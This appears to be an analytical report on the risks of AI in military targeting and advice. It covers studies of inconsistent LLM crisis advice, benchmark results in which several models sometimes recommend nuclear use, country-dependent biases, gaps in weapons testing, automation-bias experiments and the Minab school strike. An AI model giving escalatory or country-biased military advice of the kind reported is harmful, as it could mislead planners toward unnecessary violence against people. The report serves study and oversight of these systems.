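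### Different answers to the same crisis

A skew is hard to measure or correct for if the advice changes each time someone asks. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) described a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan to five models and asked for free-form advice. They collected the answers in sets of 20 and compared all 190 pairs in each set, using a score that is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate the score, they altered other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37.

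All five models had inconsistency scores higher than rewording alone would explain. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, both recommended talks through the United Nations. But one recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel for the time being, while the other recommended spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences to the fleet.

Shrivastava and colleagues then set the temperature to zero and worded the question in 20 ways with the same meaning. For most of the models they could compare, the answers varied about as much as when they repeated an identical question at a temperature of 0.2. Two staff officers who describe the same crisis in different words could thus get different recommendations even from a system with no randomness. Hiding the countries' names made no significant difference to how much most models' answers varied,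 but the models could still have favoured one side, which this experiment did not measure.

The 2026 nuclear benchmark shows how much newer models vary when they answer the same escalation prompt five times:

| Model | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
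| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Five identical answers are a strict requirement, so the overall figure of 43% makes the models look less consistent than they are. A model that gave its most common answer 84% of the time on every prompt would give it five times in a row on only 42% of prompts (0.84⁵). Such a model would give at least four identical answers on 82% of prompts, but the actual figure is 67%. The models must therefore be consistent on some prompts and much less consistent on others.

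Of DeepSeek's answers recommending nuclear use, 78% came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. A planner who asked only once could easily mistake a nuclear answer for the model's settled recommendation. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but a consistent model can still give extreme answers. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

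### Where the skew comes from

Rivera and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that models pick up this emphasis from the training text. GPT-4-Base's violent choices are consistent with this idea, since the model had no post-training to restrain it. But a model without post-training is also bad at following instructions, and the researchers had to leave the history of past actions out of its prompts to make them fit. Comparing it with the other models therefore cannot show how much of its violence came from the training text.

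The evidence on preferences between countries is better, and it points to post-training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven models before and after post-training by having them choose between countries in paired scenarios. In six of the seven, post-training shifted preferences towards the developer's own country or region. The title is a little misleading, because the examples and ratings used in post-training are also data. But the finding means that an army cannot judge a model's preferences between countries from its pre-training text alone. The study did not test military advice, so its results may not apply to recommendations about force.

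The language of the prompt can strengthen or weaken such preferences. Bladon and Bent found that the French model Mistral favoured France only when they asked in French. Chupilkin (*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, 2026) found that the language of a question changed how three models assessed the war in Ukraine, and suggested that wartime propaganda may reach models through their training text. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A coalition whose members each use their own language could get conflicting advice from the same model.

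Names can have a similar effect. In *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated the same policies substantially lower when the prompt said that China or Russia backed them instead of the United States or the European Union. DeepSeek mostly did not, until Chupilkin asked it to justify its scores. An intelligence officer may have good reason to distrust a Russian proposal, but a staff that wants a neutral assessment of its content should probably leave its backers out of the prompt.

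### What games can predict about a trained staff

One objection to these experiments is that no headquarters works this way. A trained staff would give the model orders, military doctrine and current intelligence, question its draft and compare it with other advice. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) argues that experiments such as Payne's are typically open-ended, whereas real strategic simulations have set roles, limited actions and a structured decision process. Payne's game does not quite fit that description, since it had set roles and a fixed list of actions, but it still lacked a staff.

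Jensen and colleagues accept much of the objection. They warn that a finished system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the model inside it. To check whether their multiple-choice format distorted the answers, they also added "None of the above" to some prompts. The models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of other answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Advice in a model's own words may therefore be less blunt than the benchmark suggests.

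Experiments with human participants are rarer. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which people playing NATO members faced a Russian team run by AI. The AI had to weigh Russian priorities and limits on escalation before each decision. NSI concluded that AI can sustain effective adversary behaviour and put pressure on human decision-makers. But the AI played the opponent, so the exercise provides little evidence of how a staff would handle advice from AI.

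The objection is strong against reading Payne's 95% as a forecast of nuclear war, but weaker against the findings on rewording and country names, because those come from single questions that a staff officer might routinely type. Experienced staff would probably reject a reckless recommendation, unless they deferred to the software. They would have more trouble noticing that the model had left a reasonable option out of the draft, or that it would have given a milder answer to the same question about another country.

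## Why testing before deployment misses the problem

Armed forces test software before they rely on it, but these tests can miss a model that detects sand instead of launchers, because developers usually take the test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures. If most launchers in that collection stand on sand, the model will score well in the test even though it will fail in the field.

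### A test taken from the training collection

The standard procedure is to shuffle all the labelled pictures, set aside perhaps a fifth for testing and train on the rest. This catches one problem, which is that a model with millions of weights can memorise its training pictures. A model that had only memorised them would score badly on the test pictures.

Shuffling also gives the training and test sets the same faults. If the collected data includes no snow, the test won't either. If the labellers counted burnt-out tanks as tanks, the test labels contain the same error, and a model that correctly ignored the wrecks would score lower.

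With video, even the check for memorisation can fail, because frames a 25th of a second apart are nearly identical. Suppose a developer shuffles individual frames and sets aside one in five for testing. Both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so 96% of the test frames have a near-copy in the training set.

Shaya's radar networks scored 96.8% on held-out pictures from the training scenes but only 22.8% on pictures from new scenes. A buyer who saw only the first score would have had no warning of the drop.

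### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can also get the same test score and then behave differently in use. Researchers call this underspecification. The data do not contain enough information to single out one model, so many different sets of weights fit them equally well. Chance details, such as the random numbers used to start training, determine which set a developer gets.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured the effect by training the same image network 50 times on a large collection of everyday photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 networks performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard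 deviation rose to 2.4 points. With a spread of that size, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be about ten points apart, and their scores on the ordinary test did not indicate which networks would do better on pixelated photographs.

This matters for any system that developers retrain every few months, because each retraining produces a new model in the family. The new model can match the previous one's score on the standard test and still perform worse in fog, even if developers changed nothing related to fog.

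*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for producing such models on purpose, so that a developer can find out how many different solutions fit the data. It concludes that tests on familiar data are not a reliable way to choose a model for unfamiliar data, though it acknowledges that other researchers have suggested otherwise. Both sides may be partly right. Across a wide range of models, those that score higher on familiar data could tend to do better on unfamiliar data too, but the test would still not separate two models with the same score. The paper also warns that a good result on unfamiliar data may be an accident, so a launcher classifier that passes one extra test in snow could still fail in jungle.

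### What an average hides

A model can get a high overall score despite a serious weakness, even if the test set includes the difficult cases. In a hypothetical test of 5,000 launcher pictures, 2% show launchers under camouflage nets.

| Launcher pictures | Number | Recognised | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without nets | 4,900 | 4,704 | 96% |
| Under nets | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 5,000 | 4,734 | 94.7% |

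The overall rate is 0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 94.7%. If the model missed every netted launcher, the rate would still be 94.1%, enough to meet a contract requirement of 94%.

The overall score can rise even after a harmful change. Suppose retraining raises the rate for launchers without nets from 96% to 97% but lowers the rate for netted ones from 30% to zero. The overall score rises to 95.1%, so the developer reports an improvement.

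An enemy who loses launchers will start using nets. Once nets cover half of the launchers, the original model finds 63% of all launchers, although its detection rates for covered and uncovered launchers haven't changed. The same arithmetic applies to people near a planned strike. A group that makes up 2% of the test pictures barely affects the score, however badly the software detects its members.

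Testers would find the problem by scoring each group separately, as long as they thought to treat nets as a group and had enough pictures of them.

### How much a clean test proves

How many pictures are enough follows from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate *p*, and one trial has no influence on the next. The chance of a single trial without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* such trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run is unlikely. Statisticians conventionally take as the upper bound the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

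(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A single failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. At the average pace of the American campaign in Iran, about 340 targets a day, a 1% failure rate would mean three or four failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure.

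The upper bound on the error rate is much looser for rare groups. If a model makes no mistakes on 5,000 pictures, 100 of which show netted launchers, the bound is 0.06% for the whole set but 3% for netted launchers, so the model could still miss one netted launcher in 33.

The calculation assumes independent trials, but pictures from the same flight are not independent. If 300 pictures come from ten flights, and each cause of failure, such as haze, affects either a whole flight or none of it, the test has only ten independent trials. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 26%.

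It also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions the system will meet, and no number of trials can make up for a breach of that assumption. Suppose all 300 took place in the desert, and a share *s* of the army's future operations will be in snow. The desert trials limit the failure rate in the desert to 3/*n*, but they put no limit on the rate in snow, which could be anything up to 100%. The highest overall rate consistent with the test is

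(1 − *s*) × 3/*n* + *s*

If a system makes no errors in 300 desert trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate in the desert is below about 1%, but it could still fail every time in snow. If 30% of operations are in snow, its overall error rate could therefore be as high as 30.7%. With 300,000 error-free desert trials, the worst case is still just over 30%. Engineers can often give reasons for expecting better than the worst case, such as experience with similar models, but those reasons do not come from the test.

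### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. Its stated aim is "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. The causes of failure it names, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, include human error, software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks.

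According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must also show that the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it stops or asks the operator if it can't. If the system's operating state changes, for example because of machine learning, it must be tested again. Autonomous weapons also need a review by senior officials, separate from the legal review that applies to all new weapons.

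A revision in January 2023 lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide programmes through the process, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. The revision was partly meant to correct a misunderstanding among some leaders in the department, who, according to Lawfare, had treated the extra review as a de facto barrier to building autonomous systems.

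The directive rightly requires testing in realistic conditions, but a programme office has to decide what counts as realistic. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* criticizes the directive for having no specific testing protocols for AI. A developer who expects a system to be used in a desert could meet the general requirement with desert footage. The extra review applies only to weapons that select targets themselves, so it does little to address problems in a decision-support system such as Maven, in which a person approves each target.

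On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that orders the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the memorandum allowed 90 days for the review and update, which put the deadline in early September. Tan and NOTUS wrote before then, so neither covers what a new version requires. Democrats in Congress told NOTUS that they feared the rewrite would weaken safety protocols and human involvement. It could instead supply the missing protocols, though the pressure on the Pentagon in 2026 was mostly for speed.

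### The operational test office and its cuts

American weapons go through two kinds of testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a product meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use it in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Operational testing has a better chance of exposing a biased dataset because it brings in scenes and users that the developer did not choose. CNAS, a Washington think tank, says that technical measures of an AI system may not correspond directly to its operational performance, so it wants testers to keep revising the measures (CNAS, 2025).

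Congress created the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee operational testing independently of the armed services. According to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, earlier weapons had reached troops without adequate tests, including the M16 rifle, which failed in combat. DOT&E approves test plans, judges whether the tests were adequate and reports to Congress.

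In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office cut from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number later rose to 45. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office.

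In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the testing office's remaining staff had more programmes to assess, some in fields they did not know. The staff said this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. The number of programmes the testing office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266, according to GAO data.

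Part of that drop reflects programmes that had finished testing, merged or ended, rather than a loss of scrutiny. More worryingly, as of February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes in the "middle tier", a pathway that lets the services develop and field equipment without some of the usual steps. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires. GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of an undetected fault reaching troops, according to Defense News, though such a case would be hard to confirm.

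In a separate review of testing policy, GAO found that the rules for major weapons and the middle tier largely did not reflect practices such as involving testers early and collecting user feedback repeatedly. The rules for software and urgent purchases reflected these practices better. Such practices are especially useful for AI because users are often the first to notice a decline in performance.

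### What the testers report about their own work

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers all kinds of weapons, most of which do not depend on machine learning. It rates testing as adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The proportions were similar in the previous nine years, so the 2025 cuts alone do not explain the inadequate tests.

Testing fell short in some cases because the tested version differed from the one troops received, and in others because there was too little data for a rigorous analysis. DOT&E also commonly attached conditions to test plans because the plans covered too little of the operating environment, including arctic and tropical settings. Maven's accuracy fell in similar settings, in Philippine jungle and Ukrainian snow.

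The office could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four effective (36%), compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With only 11 systems, chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in five. The share of assessed systems found survivable rose from 30% to 50%.

None of the report's chapters on individual programmes covers the Maven Smart System. Maven's planned move to a formal acquisition programme could change that, because the office's criteria for oversight include cost and congressional interest. For now, this widely used American targeting aid has no published operational evaluation of its own.

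The testers have said for some time that they are short of the resources they need to test AI. In early 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that they lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise, although new manuals were expected to help. DOT&E announced in its summary for 2024 that it planned one of these manuals specifically for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The latest report still calls for simulated test ranges for autonomous systems and for staff who can quantify the performance and risk of AI. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment, likewise describes the methods and tools for testing AI as "still emerging".

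The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found in a 2023 study that the Air Force still lacked a standard, repeatable process for testing AI systems. Outside the test office, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI is also understaffed. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

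Outsiders now have more trouble following any of this because DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on 30 July 2026. The Pentagon called this a security measure, but POGO found that the files were still on the site on 17 August, which makes that explanation hard to believe. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation from Hegseth.

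### The case for fielding early

Hegseth argues that slow testing is dangerous. According to Defense News, he called in a November 2025 speech for taking more risk in acquisition so that troops would face less of it in operations. The order to cut the test office estimated savings of $300 million a year and described some of the office's functions as redundant. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, who likewise said that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

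If tests cannot reveal how a system performs in conditions they leave out, and no test range can reproduce a war, then some failures will appear only when the system is used in war. Holland Michel calls these failures "known unknowns". This is a good argument for fielding systems early, and Maven's history supports it, since its detections improved with use in Somalia and with new images from Ukraine. Soldiers who have no drone defences while testing continues may also be killed by drones.

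Learning in use, however, depends on somebody noticing the errors, and some are much easier to notice than others. When a counter-drone system misses a drone, the error is immediately obvious. A launcher that the software overlooked may reveal the error by firing the next day. But if the software mistakes a milk tanker for a launcher and a missile destroys it, the wreck may look much like any other from the air, and the unit may record a success. If 50 of 1,000 attacks hit the wrong vehicle and the army discovers one in ten of those errors, it will count five and conclude that its error rate is 0.5%, when the true rate is 5%.

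To estimate the harm from this delay, suppose a fault sends 1% of attacks to the wrong target in a campaign with 340 attacks a day, which makes 3.4 wrong attacks a day. If the army again recognises one in ten, it will discover the fault after ten wrong attacks on average, or about three days. If it then keeps using the system during a 90-day update cycle, like the one the 18th Airborne Corps used, there will be about 300 more. These rates are invented. At the same 1% error rate, a test with 300 suitable pictures would have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault without any wrong attacks.

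The case for early fielding is good where mistakes are visible and a person can still stop them, as with software that suggests objects for an analyst to check. It is weak for faults that a test could reproduce, and weakest for weapons that attack without a person checking first. Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accept that the cuts could speed up fielding, but warn about the loss of independent oversight.

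Fielding a system early also does not guarantee that anyone collects the data needed to learn from it. DOT&E published 28 evaluations of individual systems in fiscal year 2025. In ten of them, it could not fully judge effectiveness, suitability or survivability because early fielding and early testing had not produced enough data. The office now plans to gather more data from systems in use, but it depends on a contractor for the database that holds its test results. GAO found that the office's access to test data was disrupted for about two months when work on a support contract stopped during the reorganisation.

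## Why operators approve wrong recommendations

Maven counts as decision support because a person approves each target, and the argument for fielding such software early depends on that person catching its mistakes. But the person often has little information beyond the recommendation and a memory of earlier ones that turned out well.

### What the screen shows

In the earlier example of the truck parked beside a road, everything on the analyst's screen supports the recommendation. The screen shows a yellow box around the vehicle, the label "launcher" and a score of 0.83. It may also show a short justification, such as "long covered load, two similar vehicles within 5 km".

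The analyst's display leaves out the reasons for doubt. The developer's files would show that nearly all the launchers in the training pictures stood on sand. The model may also have given "crane truck" a score of 0.15, but the display shows only the category with the highest score. The software's record on similar cases would be the most useful information. If 34 of its last 40 flags on covered trucks beside roads were wrong, the analyst should expect another error. That record exists only if somebody has noted the outcomes and sorted them by type of case.

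Giving operators a justification for a recommendation doesn't necessarily help them spot a wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The most effective designs make users verify the output independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. "Long covered load" is a simplistic explanation, since it fits a lorry carrying pipes just as well. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, but they couldn't work that out from this screen.

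### Why a systematic error looks reliable

Suppose the software mistakes 10% of ordinary trucks for launchers, and the analyst checks five video frames. If the errors were random and independent, the chance of the same mistake in all five frames would be one in 100,000. But if the software makes the mistake because covered loads look like launch tubes, it will probably make the same mistake in every frame, and the chance stays near 10%. Five matching answers feel like confirmation but add almost no evidence. Maven's early detections flickered from frame to frame, so operators could at least see that something was wrong.

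Experience with the system can also mislead operators. An analyst who has checked 400 flags in the desert and found 380 of them right has good reason to trust the software. If the unit then moves to a snowy region and 10 of the first 20 flags there are wrong, the software's overall record falls only from 95% to 93%. Unless the analyst counts the snowy cases separately, the average hides the problem, as it did with the netted launchers.

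Reliable automation seems to make people less careful. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Sometimes the reviewer shares the assumption that distorted the data. SIPRI gives the example of a system whose training data described enemy behaviour as young men carrying weapons in groups, so it flags men who are hunting or firing into the air at a celebration. An analyst from the same army may well look at the video and make the same mistake.

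### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting. The experiment tested about 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

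In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described this source as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly chose whether each recommendation was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. A randomly chosen recommendation agrees with the first answer about half the time, so if participants hardly ever changed an answer that the recommendation agreed with, they changed their answer in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed.

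How often people switched after advice from the AI depended on how much they already knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimated the chance of switching at different levels of each measure:

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

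Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The upper end of the curve is uncertain because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The rates also include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not error rates.

A bigger limitation is that participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can't tell two aircraft apart have no reason to defend their first answer, and it is sensible for them to follow a well-tested adviser. The participants may therefore have been more like an analyst faced with an unfamiliar vehicle in snow than one looking at a familiar truck.

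Participants also deferred to human advisers. They switched most often when the adviser was an extensively tested human, and followed the AI more often than the human only when both were still in testing.

### The same test with army cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials, while the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

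These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Even these figures include trials in which the participant's first answer was already wrong, so there was no correct answer to abandon. If first answers were as accurate as in practice (77% for cadets, 52% for the public), wrong advice led the cadets to abandon about one in nine of their correct answers and the public about one in three.

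Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, although the difference remained after adjusting for practice scores. They also responded to what they were told about testing, changing their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. This is encouraging if the description is honest and complete. But "extensively tested" could also describe a classifier that has passed thousands of trials in one desert, and the cadets would presumably have trusted that too.

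The cadets volunteered for a 12-minute survey in which nobody's life was at stake, so the results may not carry over to officers at war. The experiment measured errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, but could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert. In targeting, an operator might not look for a family in a courtyard because the software did not mark one.

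Research outside the military also suggests that experts are less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their work. Three studies that did find bias also used experts on realistic tasks, but their evidence was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies may have had no incentive to check, as they were often people paid online to complete tasks quickly. A targeting analyst has a strong incentive to check but may not have time.

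### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and incoming missiles. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns partly to failures in its automated tracking and its equipment for identifying friend or foe. After the automated system made an error, an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to the attack.

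The Patriot followed rules that programmers had written, so these incidents are not evidence about dataset bias. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, treats trained systems as a fundamentally different class of software. If anything, a Patriot crew had a better chance than a Maven analyst of learning how its system reached a classification.

The shootdowns show that trained crews can act on a wrong classification when lives are at stake, a condition no survey can reproduce. It is hard to say how much misplaced trust contributed. A crew that believes a missile is coming may die if it waits for a second opinion, so firing quickly can be reasonable even if the crew has some doubts. An analyst looking at a parked truck usually has more time to check, unless a commander has set a tight schedule.

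### How long a review takes

Officers told +972 Magazine that staff spent about 20 seconds reviewing each junior target marked by Lavender. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour per name, 50 officers working 12 hours a day would need about a month. An army that wants a long list approved quickly therefore needs many more reviewers or has to accept very short reviews.

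Kahn and colleagues dispute the figure in a footnote that cites a Washington Post report from December 2024. They write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted. Decisions could have taken seconds and still reflected that level, because commanders who have accepted a 10% error rate may see little need for a longer review. The footnote gives no other review time, and the Israeli military has not published one. Just Security refers to reports that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as though they were human decisions, but those reports seem to rest on the same officers' testimony.

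Even less is known about Iran. O'Connor reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That interval doesn't show how long each review took, since many teams work in parallel and planners may have prepared targets months before. Staff size may be more informative. According to Kahn and colleagues, a unit of the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. A team that small also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

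Steven Feldstein, the former American official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to check whether targets are legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. Feldstein also testified at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists four other witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

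Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the five witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that rely on AI. Three months earlier, Human Rights Watch had called for limits on the speed and scale of military AI so that it stays "within the cognitive capacities of users". None of the witnesses represented the Pentagon, which is best placed to know how long its reviews take.

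### When people reject correct advice

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, which is known as algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. A rule to distrust the machine when in doubt would not have prevented the shootdown.

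It is unclear how common such rejections are. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably much too high. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis seems to contain too many trials for that. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice. That should give about 524 trials with advice, and the AI should have contradicted the first answer in about half of them. The analysis has 516. The researchers therefore seem to have included cadets who were right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer, and to have counted them as rejecting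 its advice.

People also make targeting errors without AI. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis warned that AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. On this view, removing the software would not correct the assumptions, and neither would adding software without changing how people check targets.

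The fairest test would compare analysts alone, software alone and both together on the same cases. In the earlier comparison, soldiers identified 84% of tanks correctly and Maven about 60%. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is right 94% of the time. A soldier who always knew when to trust the software would therefore score 94%, while one who always deferred to it would score about 60%, worse than with no software. Nobody has published a figure showing where real targeting teams fall between these extremes.

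The closest thing to a field comparison comes from Somalia. Shabibi found that civilian harm there increased after American forces introduced AI into targeting, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. But the software may not have caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven arrived.

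## Why data errors pass through the chain of command and are seldom traced afterwards

Several people, including the analyst who approves a target, could notice an error in it. Others have already entered the target in a database, reviewed it and put it on a list, and each of them may have good reason to think that somebody else checked it. The American strike on a school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, is the best-documented case of an error that all of them missed. The known fault was an old target record, which is operational data rather than training data. But a training error would have to get past the same people, and it would be harder to find afterwards.

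### The strike and its toll

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Associated Press could confirm only that at least one American missile hit it (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children.

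Counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 175. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) cites the highest count, from Iranian officials, of more than 175 children and teachers. In March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed. Iranian state media eventually reported 168 deaths. After months of checking identities, the monitoring group Airwars could name 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and it puts the total between 157 and 168. The Minab prosecutor's final count of 156 includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and an unborn child.

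The true toll is probably close to 157, because the two counts that identify the victims by category nearly agree and an Iranian prosecutor had no obvious reason to understate it. The state media figure of 168 seems to have included everyone, although CNN's July report attributes a toll of 168 children and 14 adults to state media.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the Iranian force that reports to the supreme leader. The New York Times dated the fence between the school and the base to 2013–2016 from satellite pictures. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that Amnesty International arrived at the same dates. Gizmodo notes that NBC News dated the separation to about 15 years ago, which fits the pictures less well. Later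 images show three public entrances, blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. A play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website.

Nobody entered any of this in the official record. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the American military, still had the building coded as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war.

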